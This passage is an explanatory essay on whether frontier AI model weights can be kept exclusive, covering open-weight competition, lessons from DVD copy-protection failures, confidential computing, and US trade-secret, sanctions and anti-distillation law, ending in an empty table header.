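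A chip shortage is probably part of the answer too. When Anthropic can't serve all its customers, some of the work that goes to open-weight models is work it would have had to turn away.

These explanations imply very different results if a rival got a leader's newest weights on the day training finished. A rival with enough chips could take much of the leader's business if customers pay for the last few months of capability, but much less if they pay for products and trust. The open-weight record can't settle this, because every open model has arrived after something better was already on sale. Revenue is also a poor measure of military or political advantage, where a lead of a few months might matter more or less than it does to paying customers.

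### Prices one step below the frontier

Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs. When a generic exists, the original manufacturer can't charge much for the same treatment, so it earns its money on newer ones. Open-weight models can hold prices down even if customers don't switch to them. Alderson expects that many customers would leave if OpenAI and its rivals raised prices fivefold, and the companies know it.

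Taboga's figures from around K3's launch are consistent with this. The last column is the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index, which reflects how many tokens each model uses.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
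| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |

Prices at the very top have hardly fallen. OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens when DeepSeek offered R1 for $2.19, and 18 months later Anthropic could still charge $50 for Fable 5. Just below the top, the closed Grok 4.5 costs about as much as the open GLM-5.2. Competition from open models may have held Grok's price down, though xAI may simply be charging little to win customers. Running the index on K3 cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, because K3 used about twice as many tokens as the median model.

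### The letter of July 2026

K3's arrival turned this into a political dispute. The Trump administration considered measures against Chinese open-weight models, including sanctions on developers it accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories in the first three days. A later version lists roughly 270, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but Anthropic did not sign.

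The signatories argue that open weights let schools, start-ups and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and that customers who hold the weights can't get locked into one supplier. They concede that nobody can recall published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want targeted legal remedies against unlawful extraction, but no sweeping limits on distillation.

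Amodei replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. One is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than the United States has. Such a government could train its best model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. The other is misuse for cyber or biological attacks, which legitimate American companies are unlikely to carry out.

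He also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo safety tests before release. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

Amodei's sharpest disagreement with the signatories is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while developing and distributing a defence takes years. A closed model that is four to seven months ahead gives defenders useful time to find and repair software flaws before attackers can download something similar, but that is far too little time to vaccinate a population.

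Events in 2026 support both sides of the cybersecurity debate. Hugging Face had to use open-weight models to investigate the July attack, but Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Both sides also had money at stake. The signatories include Fireworks AI, CoreWeave, Lambda and other companies that make money by running models for customers, as well as Nvidia, which sells the chips. Amodei denied that protecting Anthropic from competition was ever his goal. But limits on chips and distillation would make it harder for Chinese developers to follow Anthropic closely even without a ban on open weights, so he could oppose one at little risk to the company.

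### Who pays for free weights?

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out a difference from open-source software that supporters of open weights often overlook. Programmers can donate their time to a software project, but training a large model also takes expensive hardware and energy that someone has to pay for. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks most arguments for openness reflect the interests of whoever makes them. Nvidia, for example, benefits when many companies train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips.

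Closed developers have a financial reason to keep their weights private. They earn fees per token, subscriptions, and payments for customised versions, according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*, and a company that publishes its weights lets others compete for much of this income. Publishing makes more sense for a challenger that few customers know. In the days after K3's launch, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to Taboga.

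That reason weakens as a developer gets closer to the top. Meta, whose Llama models had made open weights popular, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. Kimi K2.6, released the same month with its weights, was five months behind. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the open-weight lag that spring would have been about three months shorter. The lag therefore depends on what companies are willing to release as well as on what they can build.

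Alderson sees the same trend at Alibaba, which now offers some models first, or only, through its own paid service, but DeepSeek has made its licence more permissive. If most of the others followed Meta, a handful of American and Chinese companies would face little pressure on prices, and customers would be left with old weights that fell further behind every month.

Artzi thinks China's government may keep that from happening. He suspects state support lies behind much of the country's open-weight development, though he admits outsiders can't tell how much of it is subsidized. A government that wanted to undercut American companies could fund free models for a long time without needing a profit. He argues that products and hosting alone would then hardly justify what investors now pay for OpenAI and Anthropic.

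## What does the failure of software copy protection predict for weights?

Companies that sell programs, music and films have tried for decades to let customers use files but not copy them. Nearly all of their technical locks, known as digital rights management (DRM), have failed, and some security engineers expect the defences around model weights to fail too. The record supports that prediction for weights that run on customers' own machines, but it is weaker evidence about models such as Claude, whose weights stay on servers that the developer oversees.

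### Muffett's three precedents

Alec Muffett, a security engineer who started out on large computers in 1985, argues against guarding weights in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* (2025). He is responding to a 2024 RAND study, which predicted that protecting frontier models would become more important as they improved. Muffett expects it to become less important. He would apply RAND's advice to a company's strategy documents or personnel records, but he thinks it is useless for frontier weights because he has watched similar efforts fail with Unix, cryptography, and copied music and films.

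Unix was AT&T's advanced operating system. Universities needed its source code (the human-readable text of the program) for research, so AT&T supplied it under strict legal terms that people largely ignored. They passed copies around and hoarded them, and having one brought influence. Muffett says this lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free system that works like Unix, became a credible replacement. Unix had become a commodity, though a few commercial versions survived in niches.

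He thinks AI is moving faster. Less than two years after LLaMA leaked, hobbyists were running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs for fun. He advises giving the technology away as widely as possible and staying ahead by innovating. He saw an opening for China, Japan and India, since hardly anyone in the United States or Europe except Meta seemed willing to try this.

Theft is only part of this history. Leaked Unix code circulated for two decades, but Unix gave way to Linux, which volunteers wrote from scratch. The nearest equivalent in AI is a free model that almost matches the paid ones, and the leading AI companies' revenue has so far kept growing while such models have been available.

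Cryptography is an even weaker analogy for weights. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption until around 2000, but encryption is a mathematical method that a competent programmer can turn into a short program. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as books, which the controls didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned them back into working software. At 3,000 characters a page, the weights of Kimi K3 would fill about 520 million pages. Even someone who understands how Moonshot trained the model can't write down its weights without doing the training.

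The comparison with Linux has its own limits. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, point out that Linux improves because anyone can change its source code and offer the change back, or start a separate version. Apple built macOS partly on open-source code in this way. People who download weights don't get the training data, so they can adjust the model but can't rebuild it. The paper gives the example that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta couldn't have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

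That last claim is a little too strong, since Mistral trained a much better model starting from Llama 2's weights, but Mistral had researchers and chips. Leaked weights don't bring in volunteers who can produce the next version in their spare time, so the Unix story doesn't show that a leak would end a developer's lead for good.

### Why one broken lock is enough

The failure of locks on films and music is the best documented of Muffett's precedents. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees, explains it starting from three assumptions. Some buyers of anything widely distributed will get it in a form they can copy, people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and fast connections link those people. The "darknet" is whatever sharing network results, from schoolchildren swapping discs to worldwide file-sharing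 services.

Under these assumptions, a lock has to hold against every customer, because once one person breaks it, everyone else can download the unlocked file.

DRM also has a built-in weakness. Ordinary encryption keeps a secret from an eavesdropper who doesn't have the key, but with DRM, the customer who is supposed to watch the film is also the person who might copy it. The player in the customer's home needs the key to unscramble the film and show it, so the manufacturer can hide the key inside the player but can't leave it out.

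Film studios used this design for DVDs. They adopted an encryption system called CSS in 1996 and launched the discs in early 1997, according to the New York federal district court's findings in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000). Discs and players both carried keys, and the studios licensed the technology to hundreds of manufacturers under strict security terms. In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online names took apart a licensed software player, whose maker had left its keys almost unprotected, and found the encryption method and the keys. On 6 October Johansen published DeCSS, a program that turned a protected film into an ordinary file.

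CSS lasted about two and a half years. Hiding its keys better wouldn't have protected it for much longer, because they were only 40 bits long and a good home computer in 1999 could find one within a day by brute force.

By July 2000, one hacker magazine was linking to nearly 500 sites that claimed to offer DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, although a court had already barred the magazine from posting the program. The film studios' expert witness decrypted a store-bought DVD of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. He then compressed the film from several gigabytes to about 650 megabytes, small enough to fit on a one-dollar blank CD, and traded it in a chat room for a copy of *The Matrix*. Matching the sound to the picture took him 10 to 20 hours, but only one person had to do that for each film.

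Biddle and colleagues call this weakness "break once, break everywhere". In a better design, breaking one player would reveal nothing about how to break the others. Blu-ray, the successor to DVD, moved toward this with longer keys and a way to block players whose keys had leaked. Hackers still extracted keys from software players within a year of the first discs' release.

### What kept the sellers in business

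DVD sales grew rapidly after the discs' copy protection was broken. Just over five million American households had a player when the case came to trial in 2000. By January 2003 more than 40 million did, according to Widescreen Review's *DVD Software Sales Drive Video Industry To Record-Breaking $20 Billion Year* (2003). Americans spent $15.5 billion buying DVDs in 2004 and $5.7 billion renting them, according to TV Tech's *DEG reports DVD industry year-end sales*. Sales might have been higher if the copy protection had held, but its failure didn't ruin the product.

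One reason is that buying a film was easier than copying it. TV Tech's *DVD* recalls that Andy Lippman of the MIT Media Lab foresaw this when he showed a journalist an early prototype. He called the disc a "paperback movie", so cheap that nobody would bother to copy it.

Biddle and colleagues go further and argue that stronger locks can reduce sales. An unprotected song from a shop is as useful as a pirated copy, but a locked one is less useful, so its seller is asking people to pay for an inferior version. Their paper cites programs that required a dongle, a small device plugged into the computer, and lost sales to programs that didn't. It advises sellers to compete with pirates on convenience and low cost. The digital rights group EFF later called DRM "a total failure" at preventing piracy and complained that the legal ban on breaking it mainly hurt paying customers.

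The music industry took this advice late. American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014, though people disagree about how much of the drop piracy caused. Apple stopped locking the songs it sold in 2009. Streaming services then offered nearly everything for a monthly fee, and by 2021 revenue had passed its 1999 level, without adjusting for inflation. Streaming also hurt DVD sales more than DeCSS did. Luminate's *Is DVD the New Vinyl* puts American spending on home entertainment at $62.2 billion in 2025, including $870 million on physical discs. It dates the start of the decline in discs to 2008 at the latest, a year after Netflix began streaming.

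Software companies could also keep a program on their own servers, because customers need only its results. Salesforce has done this with its customer-management software since around 2000. Users see web pages, so they have no program to copy. Adobe went part of the way in 2013, when it stopped selling new versions of Photoshop outright and moved customers to subscriptions. Photoshop still runs on the customer's computer and pirates still crack it, but its online features require an account. Adobe's annual revenue rose from about $4 billion in 2013 to about $19 billion in 2023, partly because it added other products.

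Salesforce can keep its program on its own servers, but Netflix has to show its films on the customer's screen, where they can be recorded. In 2002 a $100 video-capture card was enough to record films from cable television. A served model is closer to Salesforce's program, since a customer can use it for years without receiving any weights. Distillation, which trains another model on the served model's outputs, is the nearest equivalent to recording the screen, but it copies only some of the model's abilities, whereas a recording captures the whole film.

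### Did piracy cost as much as the industry claimed?

Copying can even help a seller. In *Software Piracy* (1991), the management researchers Kathleen Conner and Richard Rumelt considered programs that become more useful as more people use them, because users can share files and learn from one another. Pirates are users too, so they make the program more valuable to paying customers.

Suppose, for example, that a buyer will pay $50 for a program plus e dollars for each person who uses it. With copy protection, 600 people buy it. Without copy protection, 500 people buy it and 400 copy it, so it has 900 users.

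| Value of each extra user (e) | Revenue with a lock | Revenue without a lock |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 600 × $50 = $30,000 | 500 × $50 = $25,000 |
| $0.10 | 600 × $110 = $66,000 | 500 × $140 = $70,000 |

Copy protection pays if extra users add nothing to the software's value, but once each extra user is worth more than about 5.6 cents to a buyer, the seller does better without it. Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, took a similar view of China in 1998. He said that if people there were going to steal software, he wanted them to steal Microsoft's, because they would get used to it and the company could work out how to collect payment later.

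The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, estimated that 42% of the software that people installed on personal computers worldwide in 2011 was unlicensed, and valued the unlicensed software at $63.4 billion. It surveyed users to estimate how many programs the average computer held, multiplied that by the number of computers, subtracted the programs that companies had sold, and counted the rest as pirated.

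In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that experts had two main objections to this method. The method applied results from the surveyed countries to others, and it counted every pirated copy as a lost sale. Someone who copies a $600 program might never have paid $600 for it. If one copy in five replaced a sale, the estimated loss would fall from $63.4 billion to about $12.7 billion. The alliance had already begun to call its figure a "commercial value" instead of a loss.

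Conner and Rumelt's argument applies to weights when the owner wants as many users as possible, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak. It gives OpenAI and Anthropic little reassurance, because a foreign intelligence agency that ran stolen weights on a closed network wouldn't write tools for the model, recommend it to anyone or become a customer later.

The criticism of the piracy figures also applies to weights. A thief who ran a stolen model for a million queries a day wouldn't have bought all of those queries at Anthropic's prices, so valuing the theft at list price would overstate lost sales. That valuation could also greatly understate the harm if the thief used the model for attacks or to catch up in an AI race.

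### How a model's weights differ from a film

A film on DVD and a frontier model differ in most of the conditions that made DRM fail.

| | Film on a DVD | Frontier model served over the internet | Model on customers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the file sits | In the buyer's home, with its key | In data centres that the developer owns or rents | On the customer's phone, laptop or server |
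| Who can reach it | Millions of anonymous buyers | Some staff, contractors and cloud engineers | Every customer |
| Cost of running a copy | Almost nothing | Often $20 an hour or more | Almost nothing on a phone, much more for a large model |
| How long it stays valuable | Decades | Weeks or months at the top, longer for ordinary work | Depends on what the customer uses it for |
| Who wants a copy | Anyone who would rather not pay | Mostly states and rival developers | Hobbyists, competitors and criminals |

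The number of people who can reach the file probably matters most. If each of n people leaks it with probability p, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of five million DVD owners has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking a copy, the chance of at least one leak is 99%, whereas it is about 5% if each of 50 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model's weights. Biddle and colleagues limit their argument to goods that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and explicitly exclude military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. Few people hold the weights of a served frontier model either, so the argument doesn't cover them.

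But a small group of insiders is safe only if nobody is trying to get them to leak. If an intelligence service bribes or threatens the 50 employees and raises each one's chance of leaking to one in a hundred, the chance that at least one of them leaks is nearly 40%. A teenager and two friends broke CSS, and frontier weights attract far more capable attackers.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, calls people "security doomers" if they think that states will get the weights whatever companies do, or that stopping them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He grants that attackers need to succeed only once, have many ways in and can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He still thinks protection is sometimes worth the trouble, and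 that weights in particular are a good thing to protect.

Weights stolen by a state would also spread less than a cracked film. Biddle and colleagues noted that even weak protection works well if copiers share only within small, isolated groups, because a break in one group never reaches the others. A state with stolen weights is the extreme case, since it has strong reason to share them with no one. "Break once, break everywhere" would therefore apply only if the state leaked or sold the weights. Otherwise, the state would catch up, but other countries and companies would not.

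Even if the file did reach the public, most people couldn't run a large model at a useful speed. DVD pirates already owned the computers they needed, but someone who downloaded a model the size of Kimi K3 would have to rent accelerators. This barrier is weaker than it seems, because hosting companies willing to handle stolen weights could rent the chips and sell the model's output cheaply, as they do with open-weight models.

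Model weights lose their value faster than films do, which helps the developer. Film studios needed a lock that would hold for decades, since people still buy old films. Biddle and colleagues found that DRM systems typically held for months to years, which was too short for a film but might be long enough for a model that leads for seven weeks.

Video games are a closer match, because they earn much of their money soon after release. Publishers keep paying for a form of copy protection called Denuvo even though they expect hackers to break it. The economist William Volckmann estimated in 2024 that a crack in the first week cost a Denuvo-protected game about a fifth of its revenue, while a crack after about 12 weeks cost almost nothing.

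The comparison works for a developer's profits but less well for safety. An outdated model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous, so its lock would have to last as long as a studio would want.

### Locks on other people's machines

DRM is a much better guide to models that run on equipment the developer doesn't control. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues tested nearly 1,500 Android apps with built-in machine-learning models. 41% of the apps didn't protect their models at all, and the researchers used simple techniques to extract the models from two-thirds of the rest. These models were small and most weren't worth much, but a phone maker that puts a valuable model on millions of handsets faces the same problem.

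Larger models run on customers' servers too, and the miqu leak started with an employee of one such customer. Biddle and colleagues noted that companies mostly try to stay within the law. Contracts reduce the risk of a leak, but enforcing them doesn't recover a leaked file.

Developers therefore want hardware that runs the weights without revealing them. The main technique is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed part of the chip. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security tasks.

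In a typical system, the developer sends the customer the weights in an encrypted file. The customer's chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the chip and the exact software it is running. The developer's key server checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if both are approved. The chip then decrypts the weights inside its sealed area, runs the model there, and encrypts the answers before they leave. Even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read the weights.

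Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips with such features. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use confidential computing in their cloud services. Gekker and colleagues add that confidential computing could let developers of closed models run them in customers' own buildings while keeping control of the weights. It would also help protect weights in rented data centres, where the cloud company's staff could otherwise access them.

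Encrypting weights so that only trusted chips can decrypt them resembles DRM, because the encrypted file and the means of decrypting it are both on a machine that someone else controls. It does improve on CSS, the DVD encryption system. The keys are far longer, each chip can have its own, and a developer can refuse to release a key to a chip it no longer trusts. With separate keys, breaking one chip needn't expose the others' keys, but all the chips decrypt the same weights. An attacker who extracts them from one chip doesn't need to break a second, because the extracted file runs on any suitable hardware.

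The known weakness of confidential computing is that people with physical possession of a machine can attack its hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from supposedly sealed chips this way. The risk depends on who has the machine. A cloud company with guards and cameras is a safer host than an unknown customer, and a bank is probably safer than a hostile government.

Gekker and colleagues say that these chips weren't built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. They also describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module, which they rank eighth in importance. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant box. Today's systems depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if an attacker took it over. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The owner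 would write the weights into it once, and fixed circuits would use them in calculations without copying them to the part that handles questions and answers. If the module detected tampering, it would erase its secrets.

Nobody has built a tamper-resistant module for a frontier model. Banks and governments already use similar devices to guard encryption keys, but those do fairly simple calculations, and this one would have to contain something close to a full AI accelerator. Leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years away. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. Companies short of chips would notice even that, so they might reserve the modules for their most sensitive models.

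Even a perfect module would have to let answers out. Gekker and colleagues propose limiting how much each answer reveals, for example by withholding the model's reasoning and the full list of token probabilities, or adding a little noise. They regard preventing distillation as an open problem for many uses. Each restriction also makes the model somewhat less useful to honest customers, and dongle makers lost sales through the same trade-off.

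## Can the law keep weights exclusive?

Legal protection for model weights works only against people and companies that a court or government can punish. Film studios faced a similar problem with a program that unlocked DVDs, when their court order against one hacker magazine didn't stop people from downloading it. No law is written specifically for weights, so an owner also has to rely on several older ones.

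### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law is the best fit for model weights. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has value because others don't know it and can't easily work it out. The weights of a closed frontier model clearly have such value. Whether the measures are reasonable depends on the developer. If a company let staff keep weights on their laptops, someone accused of stealing them could argue that it hadn't taken reasonable measures.

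The owner can sue anyone who got the secret through theft, bribery or deception, and anyone who knowingly uses a secret obtained that way. A court can order them to stop, award damages and, if the theft was deliberate, add up to twice that amount. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 also makes such theft a crime, and a jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding under it.

Trade secret protection ends once the secret is public. The DVD industry sued Andrew Bunner for misusing a trade secret after he reposted a program for decrypting DVDs. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an injunction against him because the secret had probably spread too widely before the industry requested the injunction. Someone who steals weights and posts them online would still owe damages, but the owner would have little claim against the thousands who download them afterwards.

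The act also expressly allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully obtained product. A rival that independently trains an equally good model is not liable either.

### Copyright, contracts and computer crime

If copyright applied to weights, it would still protect them after a leak, because an author keeps the copyright in a work after publication. Meta relied on copyright when it sent takedown notices after the LLaMA leak. But American copyright covers only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case about a picture made by an AI. People design a model and choose its training data, but an algorithm sets the weights. Companies hold copyright in compiled programs, which a machine also produces, but unlike weights, a compiled program is a translation of text that a programmer wrote.

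Even a valid copyright in weights wouldn't stop distillation, because the student model has different weights. Copyright in a model's answers wouldn't help much either, since OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights the company has in them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. These terms bind only people who accepted them, so they don't cover a thief, or a developer that trains on Claude's answers copied from public websites. They do cover the people behind fraudulent accounts, if the company can identify them. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, new accounts appeared within hours to replace those Anthropic banned.

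Courts may also limit the effect of such terms. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects public posts in bulk. He held that X couldn't use its terms to create a kind of private copyright in its users' writing. An AI company that sued over the reuse of its answers could face the same objection.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, clearly covers an outsider who breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights, but it applies poorly to people who misuse access they were given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer hadn't violated the act by taking money to search a licence-plate database, because he was allowed to use the database. By the same reasoning, an employee with proper access to the weights who copies them for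 a rival probably breaks trade-secret law but not this act.

Paid queries are harder to classify. A customer who buys answers and trains on them has permission to use the service, even if training on them breaks its terms. But an appeals court ruled in 2016 that Power Ventures violated the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. Operators who return under false names after a ban look more like Power Ventures than like the police officer. According to Just Security, the act may also suit fraudulent accounts better than trade-secret law does, since it is unclear whether a model's answers can be trade secrets.

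### The export rule on weights

For a few months in 2025, the United States had an export rule for model weights, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Published on 15 January, it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies. It exempted published weights. An H100 chip does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching the threshold takes at least 28 million chip-hours. Grok 4's training took an estimated 246 million, which is well above the threshold even if the chips ran far below full speed.

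Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. The separate Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods and technology, so a developer still couldn't freely send them unpublished weights. But both controls apply to exporters, so they can stop a developer from selling or lending its weights but don't prevent theft.

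The department has since turned to computing power. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some operators that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

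### Is distillation theft?

The law on stolen files doesn't settle whether the distillation campaigns that American companies allege against Chinese developers are legal. "Distillation is not illegal", Reuters wrote in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by Khaleej Times. When American officials complained to Chinese regulators in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

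An honest imitator has a strong legal case for distillation. It paid for the answers, the developer doesn't own them, and studying a product to learn how it works is lawful. American developers make a similar argument to defend training their own models on books, articles and websites without asking the authors. After Anthropic accused the Chinese companies in February, Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

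American courts have partly accepted the developers' argument. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but could not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In February 2025 another judge had ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used legal summaries written by Thomson Reuters to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed, but the ruling shows that training a direct rival on someone's work can be harder to defend than training a general model.

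Just Security grants that many people see hypocrisy here but argues that the Chinese campaigns are different because they relied on tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, because copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and because the US government has its own interest in keeping these abilities from China's military. The first difference is the most useful legally. The judge in Anthropic's case also treated learning from the material separately from how the company obtained it. Washington would therefore be on firmer ground punishing fraud than punishing distillation.

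### Washington's response in 2026

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists Kratsios's April memo on distillation as NSTM-4, issued on 23 April to the heads of federal departments and agencies. In the memo, the administration also promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but it imposed no penalties. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compares these steps with two decades of ineffective American responses to Chinese industrial espionage.

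Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, their lawyers worry that exchanging details of suspicious accounts could break antitrust law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that narrow exchanges would probably survive in court, and calls on the government to say so officially, as it did for cybersecurity information in 2014. In June a further presidential memorandum told the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protocols against theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026).

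A bill in Congress would go further. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April, would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract abilities from American models. The executive branch would publish their names and consider adding them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property, but wouldn't have to. Just Security defends that discretion, arguing that an official who can withhold a penalty can use it to bargain.

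Critics object to how the bill defines the offence. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) likewise wants a narrower definition, stronger evidence and protection for legitimate research. The narrower version would also be harder for Beijing to dismiss, since the American case so far rests largely on the accusers' own records.

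The bill hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Washington to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. On 5 August, Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a similar purpose, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*. It went to the Banking Committee that day (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is a co-sponsor.

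Such measures are most likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Scott gave the last approval needed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill. One of the three would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Eastland mentions no distillation measure in the package, though negotiators had not yet released the text.

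Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the strongest threat, writing on 22 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). By 15 October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). When Reuters asked about the issue in November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's July post.

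Being on the list might not stop a developer. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.AI has since released some of the best open-weight models, and American agencies say it was still distilling American models in mid-2026.

Other measures seem to be having more effect. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These accounts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's is a forecast, but they suggest that Washington can slow a rival more by regulating the data centres that rival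 rents from than by asserting rights in a model's answers.

### A foreign company with stolen weights

Suppose an intruder copies an American developer's newest weights, and a company abroad starts selling answers from them on servers in its own country. To sue, the developer would have to show that the model is its own. It could send hundreds of unusual prompts to both services and compare the answers, which should be nearly identical if the weights are the same and both services can run without random word choice. But the company could make the answers differ more by fine-tuning the model, and it would be unlikely to hand over the weights for inspection.

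An American court could still hear the case. The trade-secret act covers conduct abroad if somebody did something in the United States to further the theft, and copying the file from an American server would qualify. In *Motorola v. Hytera*, the defendant was a Chinese maker of two-way radios that had hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents with them. A US jury awarded Motorola $765 million in 2020. Judges later reduced the sum, but in 2024 an appeals court held that damages under the act could cover Hytera's sales worldwide, partly because Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows.

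Collecting the money is harder. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy protection within months of the verdict. The court can seize bank accounts and other property in the United States and bar American partners from knowingly helping the company, but it can't switch off a server abroad. The developer could also sue in the company's home country, since World Trade Organization rules oblige members to protect trade secrets, but a local judge may not want to shut down a national champion.

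Prosecutors could charge the people involved but would have to wait for them to travel. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national accused of hacking Microsoft's email software in 2021, while he was on holiday in Milan, and Italy extradited him to the United States in 2026.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control could freeze the company's American property and forbid American companies to deal with it, all without a trial. Just Security proposes a new sanctions programme that could also force foreign cloud providers to choose between the company and the American market. The company could still sell to customers at home in its own currency. It could also publish the weights, so that anyone could run them without dealing with it. The emergency-powers law behind such sanctions doesn't let the president ban imports of "informational materials", and it is an open question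 whether published weights count.

Customs officers could do the least to stop the service itself. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled that the US trade commission, whose import bans customs officers enforce, can block physical articles but not data sent electronically. The case concerned digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas. An earlier ruling let the commission block railway wheels made in China with stolen trade secrets, so it could probably exclude a robot or phone that carried the stolen model. Officers could also stop chips on their way to the company, which would limit how many customers it could serve.

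| Who holds the weights | Court | Sanctions office | Customs |
|---|---|---|---|
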